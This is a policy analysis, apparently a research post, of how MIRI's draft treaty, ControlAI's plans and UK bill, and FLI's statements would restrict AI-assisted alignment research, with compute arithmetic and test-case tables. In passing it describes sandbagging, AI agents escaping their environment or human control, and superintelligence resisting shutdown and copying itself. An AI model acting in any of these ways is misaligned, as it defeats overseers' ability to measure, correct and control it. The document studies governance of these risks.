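Article V lets people keep up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent capacity, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate how fast such a cluster could train a model, assuming that it uses 8-bit arithmetic and reaches half its theoretical speed:

16 chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

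10²² FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

An alignment experiment that uses a tenth as much computation, 10²¹ FLOP, takes about 17.5 hours. By a common rule of thumb, training requires six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the experiment could train a model with four billion weights on about 42 billion tokens. The stronger model in Anthropic's experiment is that size, so quite a lot of useful alignment research fits in this band.

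The team needs no approval for the run and can use techniques that aren't on the whitelist, which applies only above 10²² FLOP. But the draft's separate restrictions on research apply regardless of size. If the new method turns out to make general-purpose models much cheaper to train, developing it may have been illegal even though the training run was legal.

The freedom to run small experiments could also shrink. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the FLOP limits immediately for thirty days, after which the change needs the Executive Council's approval. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the research restrictions failed and this trend continued, the CTB would have to lower the 10²² limit to about 1.1 × 10²¹ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁰ after three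 to keep the same abilities under supervision. The 17.5-hour experiment would then require approval.

The decline may be much faster. In December 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match an existing model's abilities might fall by a factor of 60 each year. At that rate, the limit would have to drop to 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP after one year. Safety researchers who want to remain free to run small experiments therefore have some reason to want an effective ban on research that reduces the computation needed for training.

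### Restricted research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think a halt can't last without such restrictions. They fear sudden gains in efficiency as well as steady ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, a gain equal to about two years of typical progress. If such advances continued, ordinary computers could eventually train a dangerous model.

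Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI defend the ban in *Why a research ban?*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They acknowledge that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, but they expect that a law against publishing clever new ones would still deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. They also warn that it might take only one more breakthrough, or perhaps five, before AI systems can do AI research and build smarter successors.

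Article VIII of the November draft applies only to research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation required
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or evading the FLOP limits
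- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The CTB's Research Controls division sorts all such research into two classes. *Controlled* research may continue, but governments must monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Nobody may conduct *Banned* research, and governments may not fund, host, teach or publish it. Researchers can ask the division to clarify or change the boundaries.

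Article VIII expressly permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, if it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. Alignment isn't among the examples, and it fits the category poorly because much of it concerns general-purpose models. Most alignment research would be legal because it falls outside the scope of the restrictions, since it doesn't significantly raise capabilities or dramatically reduce costs.

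How safe that exemption is depends on who interprets the article. In their notes, Scher and colleagues describe a wider ban than the article's wording does. They write that it would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including advances in inference algorithms. Their description omits the words "significantly" and "dramatically".

The rules on prompting, which means changing the instructions a model receives, are similarly unclear. Article II's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes data generation and post-training but excludes methods that don't change the weights, such as prompting. Article VIII doesn't use that phrase, so the exclusion gives researchers little protection there. During a halt, better prompting would be one of the main legal ways to make an existing model a better research assistant. Scher and colleagues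 recognise that new prompting methods might make an old model perform much better on some critical test, and they want the CTB to watch for this.

Safety laboratories would also be closely watched under Article IX, which covers enforcement. American and Chinese auditors could work inside organisations that used to do AI research or whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. The CTB could also arrange interviews with researchers in neighbouring fields and track where they work. An alignment group at a former AI company would be an obvious candidate for all these measures.

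### The broader clause on the book's website

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains an earlier version of the treaty. Its research clause, in Article VIII, restricts any improvement, even a small one, to the methods used to create frontier models that would improve "model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Unlike the November draft, the clause does not expressly permit research on specific applications.

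Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, is safety work that also makes the model slightly more capable. Under the November draft, its developer can argue that the gain isn't significant and doesn't lead toward superintelligence. That argument fails under the website version, which restricts research that improves capabilities at all. The research might still be legal, since this version has the same Controlled and Banned classes, but someone would have to decide which class it belongs in.

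The website version also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Some safety researchers hope to build systems that people can understand from the start, instead of training opaque ones and studying them afterwards. The website version would restrict this work automatically, while the November draft would restrict it only if it advanced materially toward superintelligence or weakened verification.

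### The six test cases

The November draft's bans don't cover AI coding help or the study of a fixed model, because no one changes the AI systems' weights and the research concerns how models behave, not how to train them. A large model might need more than 16 H100s, in which case it could legally run only in a monitored facility.

AI feedback involves post-training, so whether it is allowed depends on how much computation it uses. The threshold of 10²² FLOP is quite generous. By the same rule of thumb, it would let a team adjust a model with a trillion weights on about 1.7 billion tokens, not counting the computation used to generate the answers. But adjusting a model of that size takes more memory than 16 H100s have, so the team would have to work in a monitored facility, where the CTB may slow the connections between chips so that they can run models but not train them. A safety team might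 therefore need special arrangements even for post-training that is legal.

The draft leaves unclear whether a search for new training methods counts as one training run or many. Its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which a program trains many versions of a model with different settings. If AI agents ran 100 experiments of 10²⁰ FLOP each, every experiment would be far below the 10²² limit, but together they would reach it. If the CTB counted the search as one run, the agents would need approval and could use only listed techniques, which would defeat the purpose of looking for new ones.

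The research restrictions may matter even more here. The agents in Anthropic's experiment were doing alignment research, but their score measured how well the strong model performed, so the website clause would probably cover their work. Under the November draft, somebody would have to judge whether the improvement was significant and led toward superintelligence.

Training a successor as large as today's leading models exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP and is therefore forbidden, even with human supervision and an instruction to make the new model safer. A smaller successor, trained with perhaps 5 × 10²³ FLOP, could go ahead if it were approved and used listed techniques. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the CTB check training data to make sure nobody is training a model to automate AI research. A model trained to help alignment researchers might fail that check, because alignment research and other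 AI research require overlapping skills.

How the dual result is classified depends on the word "dramatically". At a threefold improvement per year, halving the computation needed for training equals about seven and a half months of ordinary progress, far less than the transformer brought. A researcher could reasonably call this modest, but an inspector following the drafters' notes would call it restricted. The website clause would certainly apply, because it covers any gain in efficiency.

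Article IX of the November draft requires each country to set up secure infrastructure for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, and the reports go to the Research Controls division. If the division classed the result as Banned, the team could not publish it, and other developers would get neither the safety improvement nor the saving in computation. The draft has no procedure for separating the two or for letting a few trusted laboratories use the method.

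| Test case | November 2025 draft | Change under the website's research clause |
|---|---|---|
| Coding help | Exempt by scope | None |
| Study of a fixed model | Exempt by scope | None |
| AI feedback | Exempt by scope below 10²² FLOP, permission by decision up to 10²³, forbidden by scope above that without a carve-out | An improved technique needs permission by decision if it raises capability or efficiency |
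| Method search | Exempt by scope if runs are small and the methods barely affect capability, otherwise undecided | Permission by decision if a method raises capability or efficiency at all |
| Successor training | Forbidden by scope above 10²⁴ FLOP without a carve-out, permission by decision from 10²² to 10²⁴ | None for known techniques |
| Dual result | Undecided | Permission by decision |

### Running existing models

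The draft is most permissive toward inference. Countries that join may keep using existing AI services, which Scher and colleagues see as an incentive to join. Scher's August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes a similar bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear power. The permission for inference also keeps coding help and the study of fixed models legal.

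Scher and colleagues thought the draft could concentrate on training because, as of August 2025, it wasn't obvious that running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They also note that verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing model isn't doing dangerous research. If developers built a model that could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures.

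By late 2026, this assumption was hard to defend. The weak-to-strong agents had outperformed human researchers, and Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. The July open letter from AI company employees, which thezvi reproduces, says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". A treaty signed at the end of 2026 with the 2025 wording would allow continued use of models far better at research than the ones its drafters had in mind.

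This also weakens the plan for enforcing the research restrictions. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps hundreds of whom are critical to frontier development. Governments can interview these researchers, track their employment and protect whistleblowers. If someone with ordinary programming skills can set AI agents to look for better training algorithms, governments have to watch many more people. Some of those agents could run on unmonitored clusters of 16 chips or fewer.

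Controls on inference would affect safety research directly. Inspectors can tell training from inference partly because training needs much faster connections between chips, but no such physical difference separates an agent looking for signs of deception from one looking for a cheaper training method. An inspector would have to examine the agent's work, for example by reading its instructions and code. AI companies already monitor some use this way to catch people seeking help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that the monitoring is comprehensive.

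Article VII requires owners to turn off their chips if the CTB can't get enough assurance that the chips aren't doing prohibited work. In the November text, the main example of prohibited work is large-scale training, but MIRI's summary describes the rule as covering "prohibited training or research", which also covers AI agents doing banned research. Under that reading, a safety laboratory would have to show inspectors what its agents were working on or lose the use of them, and coding help could no longer be assumed to fall outside the rule.

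MIRI has not published a revised treaty that deals with this. The May 2026 summary repeats the FLOP limits and adds no separate limit on inference. MIRI's earlier plans were broader in this respect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from its Technical Governance Team, proposed an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous deployment as well as development, as a step toward an international halt.

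Much of the MIRI Technical Governance Team's later technical work still concerned training. In April 2026, the team published a post on catching illicit training spread across many sites, and in July a project on limiting the connections between chips to verify that they aren't being used for training. A fellowship project in August examined how the growing use of computation for inference might affect limits based on training computation. If a developer can get much better results by letting a fixed model work for longer, a FLOP limit on training does less to restrict what its AI can do.

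The institute's broader statements in 2026 suggest stricter control. A memo introduced on MIRI's updates page warns that AI agents will likely soon become self-sufficient and able to operate outside human control. If that is right, running an agent can be dangerous even when nobody is training a model. Another memo, by Scher, begins by noting that the policy world has only recently learned of the extinction threat, then discusses the policies proposed to address it. Malo Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed it on MIRI's behalf, so it carries more institutional weight than Scher's other posts, which he normally writes in a personal capacity.

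MIRI's mission statement calls for stopping AI development "altogether" until someone has solved the alignment problem. The draft treaty is less strict and would let developers train new models of up to 10²² FLOP without asking permission. The mission statement therefore suggests tighter limits on AI-assisted safety research than the treaty would impose.

### A halt of possibly decades

Scher and colleagues' doubts about automated alignment affect the length of the halt more than the list of banned activities. Because they don't expect early AGI to solve alignment quickly and safely, they plan for a halt that could last decades. Their agreement has no end date, but it doesn't require world leaders to wait decades if alignment turns out to be easier.

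They leave the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions open to debate, but suggest four:

- a strong alignment research field that has successfully solved alignment-related problems for years
- an established consensus about which methods would align a superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and the spread of the technology
- a single, globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution

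World leaders might add conditions about unemployment, the concentration of power and international stability. Scher and colleagues expect that governments would want years to address these other problems even if alignment proved easy.

The first condition sets a minimum time that faster research can't shorten. Ten thousand AI agents might produce a decade's worth of papers in a month, but they would not have a record spanning years. The second condition requires agreement, presumably among people who have had time to examine the work. Neither condition excludes AI help, and the draft doesn't require human authorship of the research. An alignment field that used existing models heavily could satisfy both conditions if experts came to trust the results.

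A footnote in MIRI's 2024 strategy update reports that two of its leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability and preferred to enhance human cognition first. On this view, an exemption for AI-assisted alignment research has little value, because neither today's researchers nor their AI assistants are likely to succeed. The treaty doesn't adopt that position. It lists alignment research among the work to be done during the halt, and the MIRI summary describes research into the safe design of superhuman minds as "urgently needed".

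### The exit-plan dispute

Supporters of Plan A, which would slow development but continue it, object that MIRI's treaty sets out how to halt development but not how to get from there to a safe superintelligence. In their view, the research restrictions would also slow the practical safety work needed to get there. Researchers use stronger models as assistants and as subjects for experiments, so extra years with weaker models are a poor substitute. Plan A's supporters also expect a halt to be fragile, and in wargames it often breaks down. That makes early alignment progress more valuable.

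Defenders of the treaty reply that it creates an international body that can change the rules. That body could allow development to resume once researchers produced credible safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a particular system is safe. The people making this decision will know much more than anyone does now, so a detailed plan written today would be guesswork. In the meantime, a safety team that needed more computation could apply for it, and independent experts could check whether the need was real.

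The critics reply that a body that approved development step by step would be following something close to Plan A. The remaining disagreement is then about what evidence of safety to require. Supporters of Plan A would accept a safety case based on AI control, even for a system that might be misaligned. Scher and colleagues doubt that control would work, so they would want evidence that the system is aligned.

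The draft supports part of the defenders' reply. The CTB can grant exceptions, the Executive Council can amend the agreement, and a review conference meets every three years. An appendix describes a stage in which the world directs its capacity toward alignment and related problems, and then a stage in which it builds superintelligence safely. But the draft sets no budget for alignment research and no standard for a safety case, and it gives researchers no right to the computation they need. The United States and China would both have to agree to lift the restrictions, so either could keep the halt in place even after most experts considered the problem solved.

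## ControlAI's ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems

*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's 2024 plan, bars AIs from improving other AIs during the plan's first phase. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and a co-author of the plan, gave no minimum amount of computation for this rule when he explained it on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. A safety team could therefore break the rule with experiments small enough to need no approval under MIRI's treaty.

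Miotti considers the condition necessary for all the others, because an AI system that can improve itself, or that people can use to improve other systems, will easily get past whatever limits a government sets. He also fears that humans, who barely understand current AI systems, couldn't follow what was happening if AIs improved AIs "at machine speed".

Miotti doesn't want to rely on computation limits alone, because better algorithms and longer inference can make a system more powerful without a larger training run. ControlAI's condition would cover an agent that looks for more efficient training algorithms during inference. MIRI's draft treaty largely leaves that case to its research restrictions.

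### Found systems

ControlAI didn't want to ban the many ordinary programs that help to build AI, so it coined the term "found systems" for programs that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. ChatGPT is a found system, while a tax calculator whose rules a programmer typed in is ordinary software. The condition forbids found systems from improving other found systems. Miotti singles them out because nobody designs them in detail, so nobody can predict what they will be able to do.

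People may still improve AI systems themselves, and handwritten code may optimise other handwritten code. A company may also use AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development. Miotti also excludes the use of AI to design chips at Nvidia from the ban, although better chips speed up AI development. He doesn't mention safety research among the permitted activities.

The clearest case Miotti wants to prevent is GPT-4 "considerably" helping to develop GPT-5. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asks about an OpenAI researcher who has a language model write code and then uses the code to improve OpenAI's systems. Miotti describes a spectrum rather than giving a definite answer. He says the danger grows as people delegate more of the work to a machine they don't understand, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already used their models to speed up their engineers. He says companies should have protocols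 against full recursive self-improvement and teach their staff that it is dangerous, and that courts would settle borderline cases.

"Considerably" and "at machine speed" suggest two different limits, neither with a number. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, which is considerable help by any ordinary standard. But if the limit is speed, Anthropic could argue that its engineers still set the pace by deciding what to build and reviewing the results. A safety researcher who relies on the same tools would have to wait for a court to decide which limit applies.

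### When making a model safer counts as improving it

Such a ban makes no exception for small projects or good purposes, so what it prohibits depends heavily on what "improve" means. A broad reading includes making a model more honest, while a narrower one covers only gains in capability.

Miotti's reasons support the narrow reading, because training a model to admit its mistakes doesn't make it better at escaping its limits. But under that reading, someone would have to check whether the honesty training had also made the model more capable.

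That would be difficult by Miotti's own account. He argues in the Future of Life Institute interview that there is no yardstick for intelligence, and that companies have trained their models to beat existing benchmarks until the scores mean little. Proper measurements are not expected until the plan's last phase, so enforcers in the first phase would lack the measurements that the narrow reading requires.

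The broad reading would ban more than its supporters probably want. It would cover reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), long the standard way of making chatbots helpful and polite. In RLHF, people compare some of a chatbot's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model then scores many more answers, and the chatbot learns from the scores. Since the reward model is also a found system, RLHF consists largely of one found system improving another.

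Miotti criticises RLHF as inadequate for superintelligence, but that criticism isn't a call to ban it. He compares it to training an animal that the trainer doesn't understand by rewarding it with candy and punishing it with a stick. The method reveals little about what the system has learned or how it would behave in new situations. It also doesn't address AI systems that build their successors, because the next generation may differ from the one that people trained.

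The meaning of "improve" matters more because other conditions in the plan require developers to do safety work. One forbids AIs that can break out of their environment. Miotti thinks a developer who discovers this ability should remove or constrain it, or else not keep the system. Another forbids "unbounded" AIs, whose developers can't show before deployment what the systems will and won't be able to do. A developer might meet this condition with a new interpretability method, or by proving that the training data contained no chemistry.

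Suppose a developer chooses the second route and has to remove chemistry from several trillion words of text. No team of people could read that much, so the developer would probably use a classifier, a small AI model that labels each document. The classifier is a found system that prepares the training data of another found system, and the resulting model is safer and less capable. The developer has broken one condition to satisfy another under the broad reading, but has broken none under the narrow reading.

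### The objection that the condition costs too much

Soon after ControlAI announced the plan, one reader argued in a comment on the announcement that the condition wasn't worth including. In the reader's view, it would address few threats that the other three conditions didn't already cover, or would address them badly, and it would be too unpopular to pass unless the drafters weakened it until it was useless. The reader preferred to keep the other three conditions and rely more on policies that react to dangers as they appear.

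One of the plan's authors replied that the definition of found systems makes the ban much less burdensome, since it applies to a very small subset of AI activities and leaves most harmless software alone. The critic answered that the definition seems to cover nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, so the ban is still fairly onerous.

The critics have the stronger argument. The definition exempts handwritten software, but that does little for AI researchers who want a machine to write code or suggest experiments, because the machine would be a found system. The ban would also be more disruptive now than in 2024, because AI companies now depend on such help every day.

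The critics' case is weaker on protection. A ban on AIs improving AIs would stop companies from setting thousands of agents to search for better algorithms. This helps with what another reader thought was the plan's main weakness, that monitoring large data centres wouldn't easily stop improvements in algorithms.

ControlAI's ban would only slow such improvements, because people could still make them by hand. In MIRI's report, Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from a period when humans did most of the research. At that rate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. The ban therefore works only alongside limits that somebody regularly tightens, and it can't replace MIRI's controls on research by people.

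In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short AI safety research competitions, held one on the plan's weaknesses. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* preserves the abstract of an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who examined all six of the plan's first-phase policies. The entry criticises vague definitions and finds that the policies on AI capabilities are not technically sound, without singling out AIs improving AIs. It also proposes a stricter remedy, a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up.

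A reviewer of the entry raised the issue of sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately performs badly on a test. This is a particular problem for the narrow reading of "improve", because if a model hides its new abilities, training that made it more capable can look as if it only made it safer.

### A science of intelligence, with narrow AI as a tool

ControlAI doesn't want to wait for trial and error to make superintelligence safe. Two further phases of its plan are meant to produce institutions and then a science advanced enough to build "transformative AI", powerful AI that remains a tool under human control.

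The middle phase is about international stability. An International AI Safety Commission would monitor countries much as inspectors monitor nuclear technology. A joint laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would work under national-security protection and do more advanced research than private companies are allowed to do. It would share results with member countries once it had proved them safe. If the ban on AIs improving AIs also applies to GUARD, its alignment researchers will have stronger models to study but will have to do most of the work themselves. If GUARD is exempt, it will be the only lab that can legally continue automated alignment research or begin recursive self-improvement.

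In the last phase, scientists would learn to measure intelligence. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti compares this to the history of temperature, which people could feel long before they could measure it. He would begin by giving AI systems the same tasks as human remote workers and recording exactly where they fail. Scientists could use such measurements to build a theory that predicts, before anyone trains a system, what it will be able to do. Governments could then set a limit below superintelligence and add a safety margin, as engineers do for bridges.

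Miotti also wants engineers to specify precisely what an AI system must never do and to prove mathematically that it won't do it. He acknowledges that such proofs are famously hard, although programmers already use them for some military helicopter and nuclear software. Engineers could start with a system's core components and rely on stated assumptions, such as fixed computing power and no internet access.

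Docker objects that inventors often build a product before anyone has a theory of it, as with the steam engine. Miotti agrees that people can build AI without a theory, but not that they can make it safe without one. Engineers can learn from a factory explosion, but a mistake with superintelligence may leave nobody to learn from it. Carlsmith's route to automated alignment also begins with work that researchers can check by experiment. Carlsmith and Miotti differ mostly about the later stages, where Carlsmith would rely on increasingly capable AI researchers and Miotti on a theory.

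The AI systems that help build this science would be narrow. Miotti praises AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, as progress that required neither AGI nor superintelligence. Docker suggests a similar system for proving statements about software, and Miotti welcomes the idea because people would know that the system was doing only that task. Carlsmith's alignment MVP, by contrast, performs every cognitive task in alignment research.

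Even a narrow theorem prover may be hard to reconcile with the ban. Suppose it tries and fails to verify that a new model meets its safety specification. The condition allows engineers to study the failed proof and redesign the model, because people are then making the improvement. But if a program automatically changes the model and tries again after each failure, a found system is guiding the development of another one. The automated process would be much faster, and the plan's concern about machine speed applies to it directly.

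### From AIs improving AIs to automated AI research

ControlAI's later texts put superintelligence first and mention self-improvement less. The Direct Institutional Plan, which sets out ControlAI's campaign to persuade lawmakers, asks countries to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and to prohibit dangerous capabilities and precursors "such as automated AI research and hacking". The change in wording from "AIs improving AIs" to "automated AI research" seems to allow an AI system that only drafts code for a researcher. But because the plan treats automated research as a dangerous capability, the ban could cover any model able to do it, even one used only by a safety team. The plan would also require companies to show, before running an AI, that it won't use forbidden capabilities.

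*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a 2026 essay by Leahy and Alfour for ControlAI, distinguishes superintelligence from its precursors, which are the tools, techniques and resources critical to developing it. Leahy and Alfour want each country to ban superintelligence, even if others don't. For precursors, they prefer regulation and monitoring through international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. Their reason is that many precursors, such as the use of AI for most software development, are useful for science, the economy and defence.

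Leahy and Alfour know that better algorithms can make limits on hardware less effective. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model equivalent to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell from about $43,000 to $73. But they don't propose a separate rule against AI systems that look for such algorithms. Neither their essay nor the Direct Institutional Plan mentions automated alignment.

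ControlAI's draft law for the United Kingdom suggests that the organisation has not dropped its ban on AIs improving AIs, though the essay alone might give that impression. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting. MLex (2026) reported on 7 September that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, would present the bill the next day. It has little chance of becoming law because private members' bills very rarely do, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In PoliticsHome, Sobel argues for the bill and treats self-improvement as something a superintelligence would do, along with resisting shutdown and copying itself.

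### The offence in the draft bill

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make automated AI research and development a crime in its own right. Individuals could face up to life imprisonment, and companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. This would apply only after the government issues regulations listing automated research as an "ASI precursor accelerant", which the bill requires it to do.

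The bill covers any system that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers haven't fully specified in advance, without using the term "found systems". The research in question includes forming hypotheses, designing and training models, producing training data and devising methods of evaluation. It also includes designing AI chips, which Miotti had excluded in 2024.

This list would cover a large part of alignment research, but the offence applies only where AI systems do the work "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it meets both parts of a test:

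- It determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
- Those choices were not "specified or approved by a natural person in advance of each material stage".

An AI system may therefore write all the code for an experiment that a researcher has specified. It may also propose the experiment if a person approves the design before the work begins. The critics who called the 2024 condition too onerous would find this rule much easier to accept.

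A safety purpose doesn't help a defendant. The ban on automated research doesn't distinguish between kinds of research. The bill also counts automated research as a way of facilitating superintelligence, which is a separate offence. A person charged with intentionally facilitating superintelligence can't plead that the work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind" or was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". An alignment laboratory whose agents choose their own methods would struggle to find a defence that this wording allows.

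ControlAI applies similar reasoning to recklessness. A court deciding whether someone recklessly risked creating a superintelligence must consider any extra precautions the person took, but disregard them to the extent that they were meant to manage its dangers instead of preventing its development. A company therefore couldn't excuse a risky project by pointing to the quality of its alignment research.

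Evaluators could also break the ban. Activities designed to materially improve a listed skill, such as hacking or manipulating people, count as facilitating superintelligence. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to find out how well it could hack is deliberately improving that skill. MIRI's draft treaty lets its international agency authorise safety evaluations that need training, but the prohibitions in ControlAI's bill have no equivalent. Separate rules on everyday precautions are more flexible, because ministers would have to keep them proportionate to the risk and explain why they go no further than necessary.

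### The six test cases

Miotti's spoken explanation is looser than a legal text, so the answers for the 2024 condition are less certain than those for the bill.

| Test case | 2024 condition, as Miotti explains it | 2026 draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Coding help | Exempt by scope | Exempt by scope |
| Study of a fixed model | Exempt by scope | Permission by decision |
| AI feedback | Forbidden by scope if "improve" includes safety, otherwise undecided | Exempt by scope if people choose the principles and the method |
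| Method search | Forbidden by scope if "improve" includes safety, otherwise undecided | Permission by decision |
| Successor training | Forbidden by scope | Permission by decision, but forbidden by scope if meant to raise a listed skill |
| Dual result | Forbidden by scope if AI agents found the method | Undecided |

Coding help causes no difficulty under either text. The AI system draws graphs to a researcher's instructions, and no model changes.

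The bill restricts the study of a fixed model more than the older condition did. The 2024 condition applied only when one AI system had improved another, so it did not cover agents that only look for signs of deception. The bill covers research into AI systems whether or not the research changes them. If the agents decide which patterns to look for and which experiments to run, someone has to approve those choices before each material stage. Any natural person can give this approval, so the researcher in charge can do so without applying to a regulator.

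The bill is the more lenient text on AI feedback. The judging model produces a training signal, which is on the list of research activities, but people wrote the principles it applies and chose the training method. The model therefore has no material autonomy unless it starts to revise the principles itself.

The bill doesn't define "material stage", so it's unclear how many approvals method search would need. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment worked for a combined 800 hours over five days. If each agent began one new design an hour and each design was a material stage, a single reviewer working eight hours a day would have three minutes to approve each one. If choosing the research problem and the general approach is enough, one approval at the start might cover the entire experiment. Depending on the definition, the same project could be legal or a crime that carries a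 life sentence.

Using a model to train its successor is very close to Miotti's example of GPT-4 helping to build GPT-5, even if the model is told to make the successor safer. Under the bill, a company could have its best model prepare the data and supervise the training, as long as people approved every material stage. This makes the bill more permissive than the 2024 condition. The company would still have to avoid any effort to raise the listed skills, which could be hard if it wanted the new model to be a better programmer, because programming and hacking overlap.

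The dual result shows another difference from MIRI's treaty, which restricts certain discoveries no matter who makes them. ControlAI's 2024 condition restricts how a team may search. If AI agents found the training method that halves the computation needed, even the narrow reading of "improve" would cover their work. The team could use the same method freely if people found it and AI only drew the graphs, although it would also halve the computation needed to train a dangerous model. Under the bill, a team that published the method might also face a charge of recklessly facilitating superintelligence. A court would have to decide whether the reduction in computation created a substantial risk, and whether a reasonable person with the same expertise would have gone ahead.

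## The Future of Life Institute's conditions on superintelligence and self-improvement

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for ending it. Scientists must broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support it. The Statement sets no limit on computation and has no rule about which tasks an AI system may perform. The institute lists 134,015 signatories.

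### The research behind a consensus

Scientists would need to do research before they could agree that a superintelligence would be safe, and the Statement doesn't specify who must do that research or with what tools. AI systems may therefore do any part of it that doesn't amount to developing superintelligence. Because the consensus has to come before the superintelligence, the evidence must come from theory and from weaker systems. Bowkis and colleagues consider such indirect evidence hard to judge, especially when AI agents produce a lot of it. The Statement's only check on AI-written research is that a broad range of scientists would have to find it convincing.

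How capable the AI researchers are allowed to be depends on the definition of superintelligence. The press release by Hardin defines it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The Statement's preamble sets a higher bar, describing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Carlsmith's alignment MVP, which would match the top human experts at every task in alignment research, might outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks but not at essentially all of them. In that case, the prohibition would cover it under the press release's definition but might not under the preamble's.

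Signatories disagree about whether the Statement restricts research. In the South African technology magazine Stuff, one scientist who signed it described it as a call to stop superintelligence research, which could include research on making a superintelligence safe. In the press release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Russell's reading fits the wording better, because the Statement restricts "development" and only research can produce the consensus it requires.

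AI-assisted research can't directly produce the public support that the Statement requires. But in a US poll that FLI released with the Statement, 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. So some people's support probably depends on scientific agreement, which is the Statement's other condition.

The Future of Life Institute's official policy, *Our Position on AI* (2024), is stricter about time than the Statement. It supports a moratorium on superintelligence that would last at least 15 years and continue until developers can give "satisfactory and provable safety guarantees". It also supports a pause on frontier training runs until adequate oversight exists. Faster safety research could end the Statement's prohibition sooner, but it couldn't shorten the 15 years. The institute funds some technical safety research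 and wants far more investment in it, but takes no position on whether AI systems should do that research.

### The computing caps in *Keep the Future Human*

Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* is much more detailed and includes numerical limits that do not appear in FLI's 2024 position. Its acknowledgements describe it as Aguirre's opinion, compatible with FLI's official position but not part of it.

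The essay proposes hard caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute used for any model output, including the model's training, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed of any system. The first cap is a thousand times the top limit in MIRI's draft treaty and was above the training compute of any model trained by March 2025. Alignment researchers could therefore work with much stronger models than MIRI's treaty would allow.

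The speed cap applies to a whole system of connected models, so a team of AI agents that exchange results would share one allowance. By Aguirre's estimates, the cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second equals the output of about 100,000 H100 chips. A model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to produce text at the speed of human thought, so the cap would allow 10,000 to 100,000 copies. It would allow only about one copy of OpenAI's o3 solving hard puzzles at human speed, because o3 used far more computation on each answer. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment cost $22 an hour each, far too little to pay for 100,000 chips, so the cap would not have affected them.

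Below the caps, regulation depends on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre uses the term AGI only for systems that combine all three.

| Strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One trait | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two traits | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
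| All three traits | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk |

By late 2026, some AI research agents, including those in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, arguably had all three traits. The safety case for such a system has to cover its alignment with human values. A company that wanted to use the agents for alignment research might first have to show that they were aligned, which is the problem it wanted their help with. The essay doesn't specify whether use inside a company counts as deployment. If internal use doesn't count, the company could avoid this difficulty by keeping the agents to itself.

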